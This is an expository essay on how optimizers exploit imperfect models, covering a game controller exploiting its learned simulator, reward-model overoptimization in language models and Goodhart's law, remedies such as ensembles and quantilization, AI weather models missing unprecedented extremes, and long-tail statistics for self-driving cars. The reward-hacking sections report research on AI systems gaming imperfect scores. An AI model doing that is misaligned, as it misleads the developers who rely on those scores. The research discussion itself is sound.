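Machine-learning researchers often train a *controller*, the part of a system that chooses actions, inside a learned world model or a simulator because practice there uses few resources. Training may try millions of actions, and a search that thorough often finds actions that succeed only because of the model's faults.

In *World Models* (2018), Ha and Schmidhuber trained a neural network to imitate a video game in which monsters shoot fireballs at the player, then trained a controller entirely inside the imitation. As *AI Finds A Way* (2026) recounts, the controller found a way of moving that stopped the imitation monsters from shooting. It got a perfect score of 2,100 most of the time in the imitation, but in the real game it scored worse than random play, which averages 210.

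Robotics has had the same problem. *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) calls it *simulation optimization bias* and shows that a controller tuned on a sample of simulated conditions will perform better there than in the target setting. *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) examined the failures of a planner that moves cubes with a simulated robot arm. One of the planner's learned models predicted that a missed grasp would still pick up the cube, an error that a better search can't fix.

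*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves that, apart from trivial cases, essentially every imperfect model is exploitable when the planner has a large enough range of options. A model is exploitable if it ranks at least one pair of courses of action in the wrong order. The theorem doesn't establish how large the resulting loss is or whether a planner will come across it. The paper also derives a planning horizon within which losses stay below a chosen limit.

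Short planning horizons seem to help in practice. *Dream-MPC* (2026) reports only small differences between predicted and actual returns when a controller swung up a two-link pendulum. The paper suggests that the controller avoided exploiting errors in its model because it planned only a short way ahead and replanned at every step.

### Over-optimized reward models

When developers train a language model to please people, they usually can't ask a person about every answer, so they train a reward model on a sample of human preferences and then train the language model to score highly on it. If high-scoring answers turn out to be bad, the developers are surprised because they relied on the scores to predict good answers, though the language model may be doing exactly what its training rewarded.

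Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how far the scores can be trusted. To avoid the cost of human ratings, they let a large "gold" reward model stand in for people, and trained smaller reward models, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its preferences. They then optimized against the smaller models and checked the results with the gold one. For best-of-*N* selection, the gold score followed the formula

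*R* = *d*(α − β*d*)

where *d* measures how far selection has moved the answers from what the language model would normally produce, and α and β depend on the reward model. The gold score rises at first, peaks at *d* = α/(2β) and is back where it started at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using up to 1,000 answers per question, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

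This is an example of *Goodhart's law*: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Researchers distinguish four forms of it. In *regressional* Goodhart, choosing a high score partly selects for noise, as in the optimizer's curse. In *extremal* Goodhart, the measure stops tracking the goal at extreme values, where conditions are usually different. In *causal* Goodhart, raising the measure doesn't raise the goal because the two were only correlated. In *adversarial* Goodhart, somebody manipulates the measure. *Embedded Agency* (2019) suggests that as optimization gets stronger, these forms tend to appear in the order regressional, causal, extremal, adversarial. Gao and colleagues point out that with independent normal errors, regressional Goodhart would make the gold score rise more slowly than the proxy score but never fall. The gold score did fall, so their errors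 must have had a different distribution or another form must have been involved.

Larger reward models and ones trained on more data led to higher gold scores, although training on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons brought almost no improvement. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The best achievable gain grew roughly as √(ln *M*), where *M* is the number of comparisons. They explain this by treating the task as a choice among normal random draws, which is why the formula resembles the one for disappointment. If the gain were exactly proportional to √(ln *M*), doubling it would require raising the number of comparisons to the fourth power. More data lets developers optimize harder before the true score drops, but each further improvement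 takes far more data than the last.

It is less clear whether a more capable optimizer makes the problem worse. Gao and colleagues compared language models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters and found that the larger one gained less from optimization but had almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) summarises other work in which more capable agents often exploited faulty rewards more, but in one comparison a 6.9-billion-parameter model over-optimized less than a 1-billion-parameter one.

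In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) consider an agent at the limit of capability, which knows its environment and chooses the policy that maximizes a fixed, imperfect measure of outcomes. They argue that if nearly all possible outcomes are close to worthless for people, such an agent tends to cause a catastrophe unless the designer supplies an impractical amount of information about human preferences. An agent that acts randomly is safe because it isn't competent enough to do much harm, and one with the right intermediate capability is useful. The most capable agent predicts the consequences of its actions correctly and is never surprised, but its perfect world model doesn't protect people from a faulty objective.

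### What reduces the problem

One remedy is to collect data where the planner exploits its model. In the cube-moving experiments, the researchers let the trained planner act, retrained the world model on the results, including the failures, and then retrained the planner. On the harder tasks, this raised success from 66.6% to 84.8% with one world model and from 83.4% to 88.6% with the other. For language models, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that retraining the reward model on new human feedback slows over-optimization, but each round helps less. The planner also has to fail first, so this remedy is practical only where those failures are tolerable.

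Another remedy is to make the planner avoid actions whose results it can't predict well. *Beyond Conservatism* (2026) describes several methods that steer a controller away from uncertain regions or subtract a penalty for uncertainty from its predicted reward. Developers often measure the uncertainty with an *ensemble*, a group of models trained separately, as *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) recommends for reward models. Averaging four models with independent errors halves σ and therefore halves the disappointment. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, however, averaging four models cuts σ by only 21%, and adding more models can't cut it by more than 29%. Models trained on the same data probably share many errors, which fits the conclusion of Eisenstein and colleagues (2023), cited by Aouad and colleagues, that ensembles reduce reward hacking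 but do not eliminate it.

*Domain randomization* trains a controller in many versions of a simulator, with differences such as friction or lighting, so that the controller gains little from a trick that works in only one version. *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (2021) proves that under certain conditions the resulting loss per step approaches zero on long tasks. But randomization covers only the variations its designers thought to include. Ha and Schmidhuber similarly made their imitation game more random, which made it harder to exploit, but too much randomness left the controller unable to learn.

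Developers can also optimize less. Gao and colleagues found that penalizing a language model for moving away from its original behaviour had about the same effect as stopping early, and didn't improve the gold score at a given distance from that behaviour. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) shows that stopping early can give up true reward as well as proxy reward. Gui and colleagues instead use a sample of checked answers to find the tasks where the top scores are misleading, and limit the number of candidates only for those tasks.

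*Quantilization*, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, replaces the best-looking action with a random choice from the top fraction *q* of a base distribution, such as the actions a person might take. No action becomes more than 1/*q* times as likely as in the base distribution. With *q* = 1%, a disastrous action that a person would take one time in a million has at most a one in 10,000 chance of being chosen, even if it gets the highest score from the planner's model.

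In the earlier example with a million plans of varying quality and σ = 0.5, quantilizing by choosing at random from the top 1% gives an average true value of 2.38, compared with 4.35 for the top plan. Disappointment falls from 1.09 to 0.60, but the planner gives up 45% of the value. With normal errors, it would have done better to take the top plan and shrink the estimate. Quantilization makes more sense when errors may be heavy-tailed and a mistake could be disastrous. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) notes that it also depends on knowing what a safe base distribution looks like. A distribution based on what people already do will seldom produce anything new. *Embedded Agency* adds that a quantilizing agent has no reason to keep the restriction when it modifies itself or builds a successor.

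## How models perform outside the conditions they learned from

A planner can correct its estimates if it knows how large its errors usually are, but it can learn this only from conditions it has already encountered. In new conditions, its accuracy depends largely on whether its world model summarises past data or represents the processes that produced them. Both kinds of model can be equally accurate until conditions change. Weather forecasting allows a direct comparison, because forecasters run both kinds side by side and can soon check the forecasts against the actual weather.

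### Fit and structure

Suppose someone drops a stone many times and measures how far it has fallen at different moments from 1 to 1.5 seconds after release. Ignoring air resistance, it falls 4.9*t*² metres in *t* seconds. A straight line through the first and last points is wrong by at most 31 centimetres between them. At 3 seconds, the line predicts 29.4 metres, but the stone has fallen 44.1 metres.

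A more flexible curve can remove the error within the measured range without fixing the error outside it. The formula 4.9*t*² + (*t* − 1)(*t* − 1.25)(*t* − 1.5) stays within about 6 millimetres of the true distance over the measured range, too small a difference to detect with a stopwatch. At 3 seconds it is wrong by more than 5 metres. Many curves fit the measurements, and the measurements alone aren't enough to tell which to trust at 3 seconds.

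The law of falling bodies extrapolates because it has the right structure. Gravity accelerates a stone at the same rate at 3 seconds as at 1, so the law has only one constant, and data from any part of the fall can be used to estimate it. But the law omits air resistance, which is present from the start but too small to notice at low speeds. It grows as the stone speeds up, and a stone dropped from an aircraft eventually stops accelerating.

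Causal relations can hold in new conditions for the same reason. Suppose a shop sends coupons to its best customers, and its model learns that people with coupons spend more. The model predicts sales well as long as the shop keeps choosing recipients the same way. If the shop relies on the prediction and sends coupons to everyone, sales will fall short of the prediction, because the coupons didn't cause most of the spending. Planners are especially prone to this mistake, since acting on a prediction can change the conditions.

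Physics-based weather models solve the equations of motion of the atmosphere, which apply equally to conditions inside and outside the historical record. AI weather models are neural networks that learn from a few decades of past weather. Most train on ERA5, a reconstruction that combines observations with a physical model, usually using data from 1979 onwards. AI models run 10,000 to 100,000 times faster than physics-based models, and the best match or beat them on standard tests.

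### Removing the strongest storms from the training data

Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, tested whether the AI model FourCastNet could forecast storms stronger than any in its training data. They prepared five training sets from the weather of 1979–2015:

- all the data
- the data without any moment when the pressure somewhere in the tropics was below 988 hectopascals (hPa), which roughly removes cyclones of Categories 3 to 5
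- a set of the same reduced size that kept these storms but lost other data at random
- the data without strong storms in the Western Pacific
- the data without strong storms in the North Atlantic

The researchers trained 25 networks, five on each training set, from different random starting points, and tested them on the 20 Category 5 storms of 2018–2023. For each storm, the five networks trained on the same set together produced 255 forecasts from slightly different initial conditions.

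In 2023, Hurricane Lee's winds strengthened by 85 miles per hour in a day. Networks trained on all the data forecast this about a day late, but nearly all their forecasts reached Category 5 pressure. Networks trained with random data removed did about as well, so a smaller training set alone was not enough to cause a failure. Networks trained without strong storms always forecast that Lee would weaken at first, and they kept its pressure above 980 hPa for all five days, which would have made it a moderate Category 3 storm. Results were similar for the other Category 5 storms. When Sun and colleagues started a forecast after the storm had already passed the 988 hPa limit of these networks' training data, the networks forecast that it would weaken back towards that range.

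A forecaster would have had no warning of this failure. The networks trained without strong storms predicted global weather, weaker cyclones and the paths of the strongest cyclones about as well as the other networks did. Their forecasts also gave no sign of being unreliable, since none of the 255 they made for Hurricane Lee predicted a Category 5 storm.

The networks whose training data lacked strong storms from only one ocean did much better. They forecast strengthening in every storm tested in that ocean, and many of these storms reached Category 5 pressure. For three of the 13 Western Pacific storms, the networks trained without strong storms from there did about as well as those trained on all the data. They may have done worse on the other ten because fewer intense storms were left in training.

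Every network had seen low pressure in training, because cyclones outside the tropics often fall below 988 hPa and the data contained plenty of them. These examples didn't help with tropical cyclones, which draw their energy from condensing water rather than from contrasts between warm and cold air, and so have a different relationship between wind and pressure. Novelty therefore depends on the physical regime as well as on how far a value exceeds the record. A Category 5 storm in the Atlantic was less novel than its strength would suggest to a network trained on Category 5 storms in the Pacific, because storms in the two oceans belong to much the same regime.

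Dubai's rainfall in 2024 may be another example. It was unprecedented there, but the AI weather model GraphCast predicted it well, possibly because its training data contained similar extremes from other regions. The Institute for Climate and Sustainable Growth's *AI Weather Models Can Predict Unprecedented Extreme Events* reports that such models can learn this way.

Sun and colleagues also checked whether the forecasts obeyed a physical law. Above the lowest layer of a real cyclone, the pressure force towards the centre roughly balances the forces from the storm's rotation and the Earth's. In the forecasts, this balance broke down within about 200 kilometres of the centre, even for networks trained on all the data. Those networks still forecast Category 5 storms fairly well, so a model can be useful in familiar conditions while getting the underlying mechanics wrong. Both kinds of network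 made this error, so it can't fully explain why only one kind missed the strongest storms.

Sun and colleagues tested only one AI model on one type of extreme weather, though they expect similar models to share the weakness. The result does not mean that AI forecasts of today's hurricanes are poor, since the models that forecasters use have Category 5 storms in their training data. Google DeepMind's *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (2026) claims that its WeatherNext model can give an extra day of warning.

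### Record heat, cold and wind

Zhang, Fischer and colleagues studied many more events in *Numerical models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (2025). They divided the world into grid cells and counted a record whenever a cell's temperature or wind went beyond every value for the same calendar month in 1979–2017. By this definition, 2020 had 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. They compared three AI models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, with HRES, the high-resolution physics model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts.

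Over the whole year, GraphCast and FuXi forecast temperature more accurately than HRES at most lead times, and all three AI models did better on wind. For record-breaking events, however, HRES beat all three at almost every lead time, with the largest advantage in the first few days. The AI models forecast too few records and underestimated how extreme they would be. Their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which an event broke the record, as if their forecasts were loosely capped near the highest local value in the training data. HRES's errors on temperature records hardly depended on that margin. The AI models also tended to be wrong about the same events, so using all three would protect a forecaster less than using three models with independent errors.

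Zhang and colleagues concluded that AI models have a structural problem with extrapolation. *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (2026) gives a mathematical account of why this might happen. In its derivation, models underestimate extremes by an amount that depends on the training data and the loss function (the measure of error that training minimises), but not on the design of the network, as long as the network is large enough. If this is right, a larger network trained in the same way would still underestimate extremes.

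*Science Advances* published the study in April 2026. Co-author Sebastian Engelke said in a press release from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT, 2026) that physics-based models remain indispensable for the most extreme events. Suggested remedies include adding simulated extremes to the training data and building hybrids of physical and AI models. Both would supply some of the missing structure, since the simulations also come from physical models.

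### The forecaster's dilemma

Several replies in 2026 argued that the test had made the AI models look worse than they were. It included forecasts only for occasions when a record was broken, and even an ideal forecast would look biased under that rule.

Suppose that afternoon temperatures in a town average 30°C in July. A forecaster's predictions vary around this average with a standard deviation of 4 degrees. Influences that nobody could foresee then add an independent error with a standard deviation of 2, and both distributions are normal. Her forecasts are as good as they can be: on days when she forecasts 38°C, the temperature averages 38°C. Now consider only the days that reached 40°C. Her average forecast for those days was

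30 + 4²/(4² + 2²) × (40 − 30) = 38°C

For days that reached 45°C, the forecaster predicted 42°C. This was 3 degrees short, compared with 2 degrees short on the less extreme hot days, although she made no mistake she could have corrected. On many of the days that reached 45°C, something unforeseeable pushed the temperature up. Selecting the highest outcomes therefore picks out forecasts that were too low, which is the reverse of the optimizer's curse.

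A forecaster scored only on days of extreme heat could improve her results by forecasting extreme heat more often than she expects it, because her false alarms wouldn't count. Statisticians call this the *forecaster's dilemma*. Larger errors on days that break records by a wider margin are therefore not, by themselves, evidence that a model can't extrapolate.

The dilemma affects AI models and HRES differently. HRES simulates one possible future, whereas GraphCast and similar models learn to minimise squared error, so they predict something close to the average of all possible futures. That average has milder extremes than most of the individual futures. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) shows the same effect within physics-based forecasting. During record-breaking heat, HRES forecast higher temperatures than the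 average of the European Centre's own set of physics simulations in more than 80% of cases, and therefore had much smaller errors. Both forecasts used the same physics, and the second did worse simply because it was an average.

Zhang and colleagues anticipated part of this objection and ran a second comparison on occasions when the forecast, rather than the weather, broke the record. HRES still performed better. So the dilemma probably doesn't explain the whole result, although it weakens the evidence from the growing errors.

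Zhongwei Zhang, the study's lead author, later co-wrote a reassessment. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared HRES with three AI models on the weather records set in 2022. The table shows how often each model missed a record, how many of its forecasts of records were false alarms, and how many records it forecast for each one that occurred.

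| Model | Heat records missed | False alarms among heat forecasts | Heat records forecast per record observed | Wind records missed | False alarms among wind forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 47% | 65% | 1.52 | 62% | 62% |
| GraphCast | 70% | 50% | 0.60 | 91% | 68% |
| Aurora | 73% | 29% | 0.38 | 90% | 36% |
| Pangu-Weather | 82% | 50% | 0.37 | 96% | 76% |

HRES missed fewer heat records, but about two in three of its heat-record forecasts were false alarms. It did better on scores that ignored false alarms, while the AI models did better at longer lead times on a score that penalises a false alarm three times as heavily as a comparable miss. Biegert, Zhang and colleagues found that all the models contained similar amounts of information about extremes, with Pangu-Weather somewhat behind, and that most of the differences came from calibration. The right score depends on the user.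 A city that can open cooling centres cheaply would rather have HRES's false alarms than Aurora's misses, while one that has to evacuate people might prefer the misses.

A biased forecast can still be informative. If a model never forecasts more than 38°C, but its forecasts of 38°C are often followed by 40°C, a user can learn to treat 38°C as a warning of 40°C. Biegert, Allen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events*, corrected every model's forecasts in the same way to measure this information. For records in 2020, GraphCast beat HRES on every variable, type of record and lead time they tested. In the reassessment for 2022, HRES came first at short lead times even after correction.

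But the correction used outcomes from the test year, including the extremes the models were meant to predict, and a planner in a new regime has no such outcomes to learn from. When Biegert, Allen and colleagues instead fitted the correction to earlier years for HRES and Pangu-Weather, the ranking mostly held, but the forecasts usually fell further short of their potential at more extreme thresholds.

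### Forecasting probabilities

In weather forecasting, an *ensemble* is a set of forecasts that together show how likely different outcomes are. The European Centre's physics ensemble runs 50 slightly different simulations because small uncertainties about today's weather grow quickly. Newer AI models also produce ensembles, so the two can be compared without setting an average against a single possible future.

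*Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) tested four AI ensembles against the physics ensemble on land records in 2022. Its main score penalizes forecasts for placing too much or too little probability beyond the old record. The score also includes occasions when no record fell, so a forecaster can't improve it by exaggerating.

Two days ahead, the AI ensembles improved on the physics ensemble by 18–34% for heat records and 34–41% for cold records. Ten days ahead, the improvements fell to 2–10% for heat and 9–17% for cold. Three of the AI ensembles also did 16–19% better on wind records two days ahead, but GenCast-mini, a small version of a Google DeepMind model, did 29% worse.

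Van Velthoven and colleagues then raised the threshold to two standard deviations beyond the old record, based on how much each place's monthly extremes vary from year to year. The AI ensembles' advantage in two-day forecasts grew to 55–62% for heat. For cold, it shrank for three ensembles but remained at 20% or more. The advantage for wind also shrank. In ten-day forecasts of wind, two of the AI ensembles that had led at the old record were about 5% worse than the physics ensemble.

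The heat result is weaker evidence of extrapolation than it looks. Only 28 combinations of place and time passed the higher heat threshold, and some of them probably belonged to the same heatwave. Much of the improvement came from occasions when no such heat occurred, since the physics ensemble forecast it about eight times too often. Avoiding false alarms is useful, but it doesn't show that a model can predict an unprecedented heatwave. On the 28 occasions when such heat did occur, WeatherNext 2, another of the AI ensembles, did 18% worse than the physics ensemble on a score covering the whole range of temperatures. The cold result is more impressive, because WeatherNext 2 had about half the physics ensemble's average error beyond the threshold on the 203 occasions when such cold occurred.

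Wessel and colleagues found a clearer advantage for AI on heat when they tested two AI ensembles, WeatherGen and WeatherNext 2, up to five days ahead. Between 39% and 45% of heat records in 2022 were hotter than every forecast in the physics ensemble, compared with 11–21% for WeatherGen and 9–17% for WeatherNext 2. On the day of London's heatwave that July, the temperature was higher than all 50 physics forecasts made 12 hours earlier, while the AI ensembles gave substantial probability to temperatures near it.

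A simple statistical correction, fitted to two earlier years of physics forecasts, cut the physics ensemble's share of missed records to 9–16%, though the AI ensembles still did better on scores that also count false alarms. The correction worked because many of the misses came from biases that earlier data could reveal, and having the right equations for the atmosphere didn't prevent those misses. Near the ground, physics models approximate processes that are too small or complicated to simulate directly. Forecasters have long had trouble with the still layers of air that form at night, for example.

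### Which records fell

Weather stations cover the world unevenly, so researchers usually check forecasts against a reconstruction of the weather. Wessel and colleagues compared two such reconstructions, ERA5 and the starting conditions of HRES forecasts. ERA5 contained 622,799 heat records in 2022 and the HRES data contained 795,818, but only 317,268 appeared in both. Many of the remaining records were close to each other in place and time, but the disagreement was still large enough to change which model won. WeatherGen and WeatherNext 2 clearly beat the physics ensemble when judged against the HRES data, which their developers had used to prepare them, but lost on some scores when judged against ERA5. An earlier version of GenCast trained on ERA5 showed the opposite pattern.

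Van Velthoven and colleagues got similar results when they repeated part of the original study. For temperature records in 2020, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi all had smaller errors than HRES when judged against ERA5, but larger errors when judged against HRES data. For observed wind records, HRES had smaller errors against both datasets. The AI models' weakness may therefore be most real for wind, at least for models that predict a single value.

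The choice of reference data may also explain why the physics ensemble can appear biased in opposite directions. Van Velthoven and colleagues found that it forecast the most extreme heat far too often when judged against ERA5, while Wessel and colleagues, using HRES data, found that it forecast heat records about a third too rarely. The studies also used different grids and thresholds, so the reference data may be only part of the reason.

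Wessel and colleagues also checked the results against measurements from 5,778 weather stations. WeatherNext 2 was 10% better than the physics ensemble at forecasting whether a heat record would be broken three days ahead, and 19% better at three and a half days. WeatherGen was 7% and 16% better. These margins are smaller than those against the HRES data, but they support the same conclusion, and neither AI model trained directly on the station measurements. But for about half of the station records, every forecast in each AI ensemble was too low.

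Researchers also disagree about how much record-breaking weather tests extrapolation. A record temperature for one town in May can be ordinary for another town, or for the same town in July. A global AI model might therefore forecast it by drawing on familiar conditions, as FourCastNet drew on storms in another ocean. Studies of record-breaking weather mostly test whether models can apply what they learned in one place or season to another. Sun and colleagues removed every strong tropical storm from the training data, which is closer to what a planner faces when trying something that nobody has done anywhere.

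Wessel and colleagues say their results do not rule out limits on extrapolation, and that we still don't know whether AI can forecast unprecedented cyclones or rainfall. Zhang and Engelke told Physics World (2026) that they were testing probabilistic AI models and suspected these would have similar limits. *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026) applies the removal test to rain by withholding the 96 most extreme storm periods, including Hurricane Harvey, from a model's training data. The paper still describes the general question of extrapolation as open.

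### Whether scale closes the gap

Zhang and colleagues note that neural networks have had trouble outside their training data in other fields, including image classification, protein research and language. Some of this work is about whether better or larger models have less trouble.

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) made new test sets for two standard collections of photographs, following the original procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new ImageNet photographs. But models that did better on the old test also did better on the new one, usually by a larger margin. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) plotted accuracy under changed conditions against accuracy under the original conditions for many models and kinds of change. The points often lay close to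 a straight line, whatever the type of model. These results support the reduction view, since improvement on familiar tasks carried over to less familiar ones.

The pattern had exceptions, including some artificially corrupted images and tissue samples from a new hospital. FourCastNet would be an extreme exception, because its versions had nearly the same ordinary accuracy, yet some forecast Category 5 storms and others missed them all. Ordinary accuracy seems to predict performance well when the new conditions resemble the old ones, but poorly when the new task depends on something missing from the training data.

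Materials science has a similar division. *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials* (Li, Rubungo and colleagues, 2025) reports more than 700 tests in which models had to predict the properties of materials with chemistry or crystal structures absent from their training data. The models did well on most tests, and even simple models often succeeded. But when the researchers compared the materials by the features the models used, most of the test materials lay in regions that the training data covered well. More data or longer training helped mainly in those regions, where the models were interpolating, while on tests outside them it helped little and sometimes made predictions worse.

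More training could still help if it led a model to learn the structure behind its data. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether this happens in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* by training a transformer, the type of network used in language models, on simulated orbits of planets. It predicted the planets' future positions accurately. They then trained it further to predict the forces on the planets and searched for the formula that best described its answers. The formula was not Newton's law of gravity, and it differed between samples of solar systems. The model's predictions would be good enough for pointing a telescope at a planet, but not for sending a spacecraft between planets, which requires knowing the forces.

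## How fast rare events run out as experience grows

A planner that never leaves familiar conditions still meets kinds of events it has not seen before. A robotaxi company can know a city's streets well and have no record of a loose horse. Each such event is improbable, but there are so many kinds that one or another keeps turning up. How quickly the planner runs out of new kinds depends on how steeply frequency falls from the common kinds to the rare ones.

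Suppose a company logs every unusual event its cars encounter in one city, ranks the types from most to least common, and finds that each type's share of the events is proportional to 1/rank^1.25.

| Rank | Type | Share of unusual events |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Double-parked van | 21.8% |
| 2 | Roadworks | 9.1% |
| 10 | Fallen branch | 1.2% |
| 100 | Mattress in the lane | 0.07% |
| 1,000 | Loose horse | 0.004% |

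About one in 26,000 unusual events is a loose horse, but even rarer types of event together make up more than 15% of the total. This pattern, in which many kinds of event are each rare but together common, is called a *long tail*.

### The unseen mass

The *unseen mass* is the chance that the next event will be of a type the planner has never met. Let type *i* have probability *p*ᵢ each time, independently of what came before. The chance that it has not appeared in *n* events is (1 − *p*ᵢ)ⁿ, and the chance that it comes next is *p*ᵢ. Multiplying the two and adding up over all types gives the average unseen mass:

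Σ *p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ)ⁿ

*Learning Curve Theory* (Hutter, 2021) uses this formula to model machine learning. Its learner memorises every type it sees and answers correctly whenever one recurs, so it fails only on new types and its error rate equals the unseen mass. Most of the error comes from types with a probability near 1/*n*, since more common ones have nearly all appeared and much rarer ones seldom come up.

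The company doesn't know the true probabilities, but it can estimate the unseen mass from its log. The method goes back to work by Alan Turing and Irving J. Good at Bletchley Park in the 1940s, according to *Optimal estimation of high-order missing masses, and the rare-type match problem* (2023). The *Good–Turing estimate* is the number of types seen exactly once, divided by *n*. If a type appeared only once, removing that event from the log leaves no others of its type. The estimate is therefore the share of events that would have been new to a planner that had seen all the others.

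In the invented city, a log of 1,000 events would contain about 340 types on average, 272 of which would appear only once, so the estimated unseen mass is 272/1,000, or 27%. Using a formula in *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (Ben-Hamou, Boucheron and Ohannessian, 2014), we can predict that the next 1,000 events will add about 252 more types, roughly three-quarters as many as the first 1,000.

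*On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass* (2015) reports that the estimate works for heavy tails but can fail when frequencies fall off very steeply, and that no method works for every distribution. Ben-Hamou and colleagues also assume that events are independent, but one snowstorm can add many related events to a log.

### The shape of the tail

If there are *m* equally likely types of event, the chance that the next event is of a type not yet seen is about *e*^(−*n*/*m*) after *n* events. With 1,000 types, this chance halves with every 693 further events, so the surprises soon run out.

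In a *power-law* tail, the frequency of a type falls as 1/rank^(1/α), where α lies between 0 and 1 and a higher α means a heavier tail. The invented city has α = 0.8. Ben-Hamou and colleagues use a theorem of Karlin's that the number of types seen once grows roughly as *n*^α. The unseen mass is roughly that number divided by *n*, so it falls as *n*^(α−1). Halving it takes 2^(1/(1−α)) times the experience, which is 4 times at α = 0.5 and 32 times at α = 0.8.

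| Events so far | 1,000 equally likely types | Power law, α = 0.5 | Power law, α = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90% | 6.9% | 43% |
| 10,000 | 0.005% | 0.7% | 17% |
| 1,000,000 | practically 0 | 0.07% | 7% |

A planner can estimate α by dividing the number of types seen exactly once by the total number of types seen. In the invented log, this is 272/340, or 0.8. In about the first 20,000 words of a book, Hutter found that more than half of the distinct words appeared only once, which suggests an α above 0.5. A power law fitted the learning curve for this text reasonably well at first, but the error later fell faster because the text contained a finite number of words. The number of kinds of event in a city may also be finite, but the faster decline starts only once even the rarest kinds have had a good chance to appear.

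The number of surprises each year can rise even as the chance that any given event is new falls. If a fleet doubles its driving every year, the number of new types of event it meets each year grows by a factor of 2^α, or 74% a year at α = 0.8.

### What intelligence changes

Hutter's learner treats a mattress and a ladder in the road as unrelated. A system that generalizes can class both as "large object to steer around", and then a sofa is no longer new to it. Suppose this merging reduces the 340 types in the log to 227, and the 272 seen once to 136. The unseen mass halves with no more driving, while halving it without merging would have taken 32 times the experience. α also falls to about 0.6, which means the tail is thinner and the next halving takes less than 6 times the experience.

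Learning the rules behind the events can help even more. *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (2025) contrasts Hutter's model with one in which hidden rules generate the data. In the second model, the error stays high until the learner has enough examples to infer the rules, then drops steeply.

Merging events into one type works only if they call for the same response. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* (2026), the engineer Philip Koopman compares a pedestrian resting a hand on the pole of a stop sign with a construction worker holding up a stop sign on a pole. A car should stop at the pedestrian's sign and drive on when the way is clear, but it should wait at the worker's sign until the worker turns it round. A system that treats the two as the same type will log fewer new types but still respond wrongly to one of them.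 Everything in both scenes is common on its own, but ordinary things can combine in far more ways than any training set covers.

Current training methods may also need many examples of a type before they handle it well. *Why Learning from Data Gets Harder in the Tail* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) analyses a small neural network whose common examples have two equally correct answers. These examples keep pushing the network in random directions, creating noise that grows as the square root of the number of training steps. The signal from a rare type grows in proportion to the number of steps multiplied by the type's probability, *p*. For the signal to outgrow the noise, the network needs a number of steps proportional to 1/*p*², so a type ten times as rare takes a hundred times the training. A learner that memorizes examples needs only about 1/*p* steps.

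For a tail with α = 0.8, their result means halving the error takes about 1,000 times as much data, instead of 32 times. The authors run Mobileye, which sells driving systems and promotes its own approach to the problem. Their networks are also far smaller than real ones. But if they are right about the cause, a better learning method could reduce the error a lot without any new data.

Entering a new regime raises the unseen mass because it changes the frequencies of events. Suppose a fleet has brought its unseen mass down to 1% in a warm city and then expands to a snowy one, where 80% of unusual events follow the old frequencies and 20% are of types found only in snow. The unseen mass jumps to about 21%. Most of the old experience still applies, although some familiar events may need a new response on ice. The Good–Turing estimate from the old log stays at 1% and does not reflect the increase.

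### Proving that a failure is rare

Even a planner that has dealt with nearly every dangerous event will find this hard to prove. In 2016, Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a report from the research organisation RAND, asked how far self-driving cars would have to travel without a death to show that they are no deadlier than human drivers. The US rate in 2013 was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so a car that matched it would have a chance *F* = 0.0000000109 of a death in each mile. Its chance of covering *n* miles without a death would be (1 − *F*)ⁿ. For 95% confidence, this chance has to be no more than 5%:

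*n* = ln(0.05)/ln(1 − *F*) ≈ 3/*F* ≈ 275 million miles

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover the required 275 million miles. A single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. If the cars were 20% safer than human drivers, showing it would take about 5 billion miles, or 11 billion for an 80% chance that the test succeeds. Kalra and Paddock point out that safer cars are harder to assess because they produce fewer failures to count.

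Driverless Future objects that RAND counted deaths instead of fatal crashes, and puts the required distance at 291 million miles. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) argues that the estimates in the billions rely on a normal approximation that is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes. The 275 million figure doesn't use that approximation, but it does make a stronger assumption, that the risk per mile stays the same. Waymo's robotaxis had covered almost 275 million miles by June 2026, but their software and territory changed over that distance. The human benchmark changes too. At the 1994 rate of 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles, 173 million miles would have been enough.

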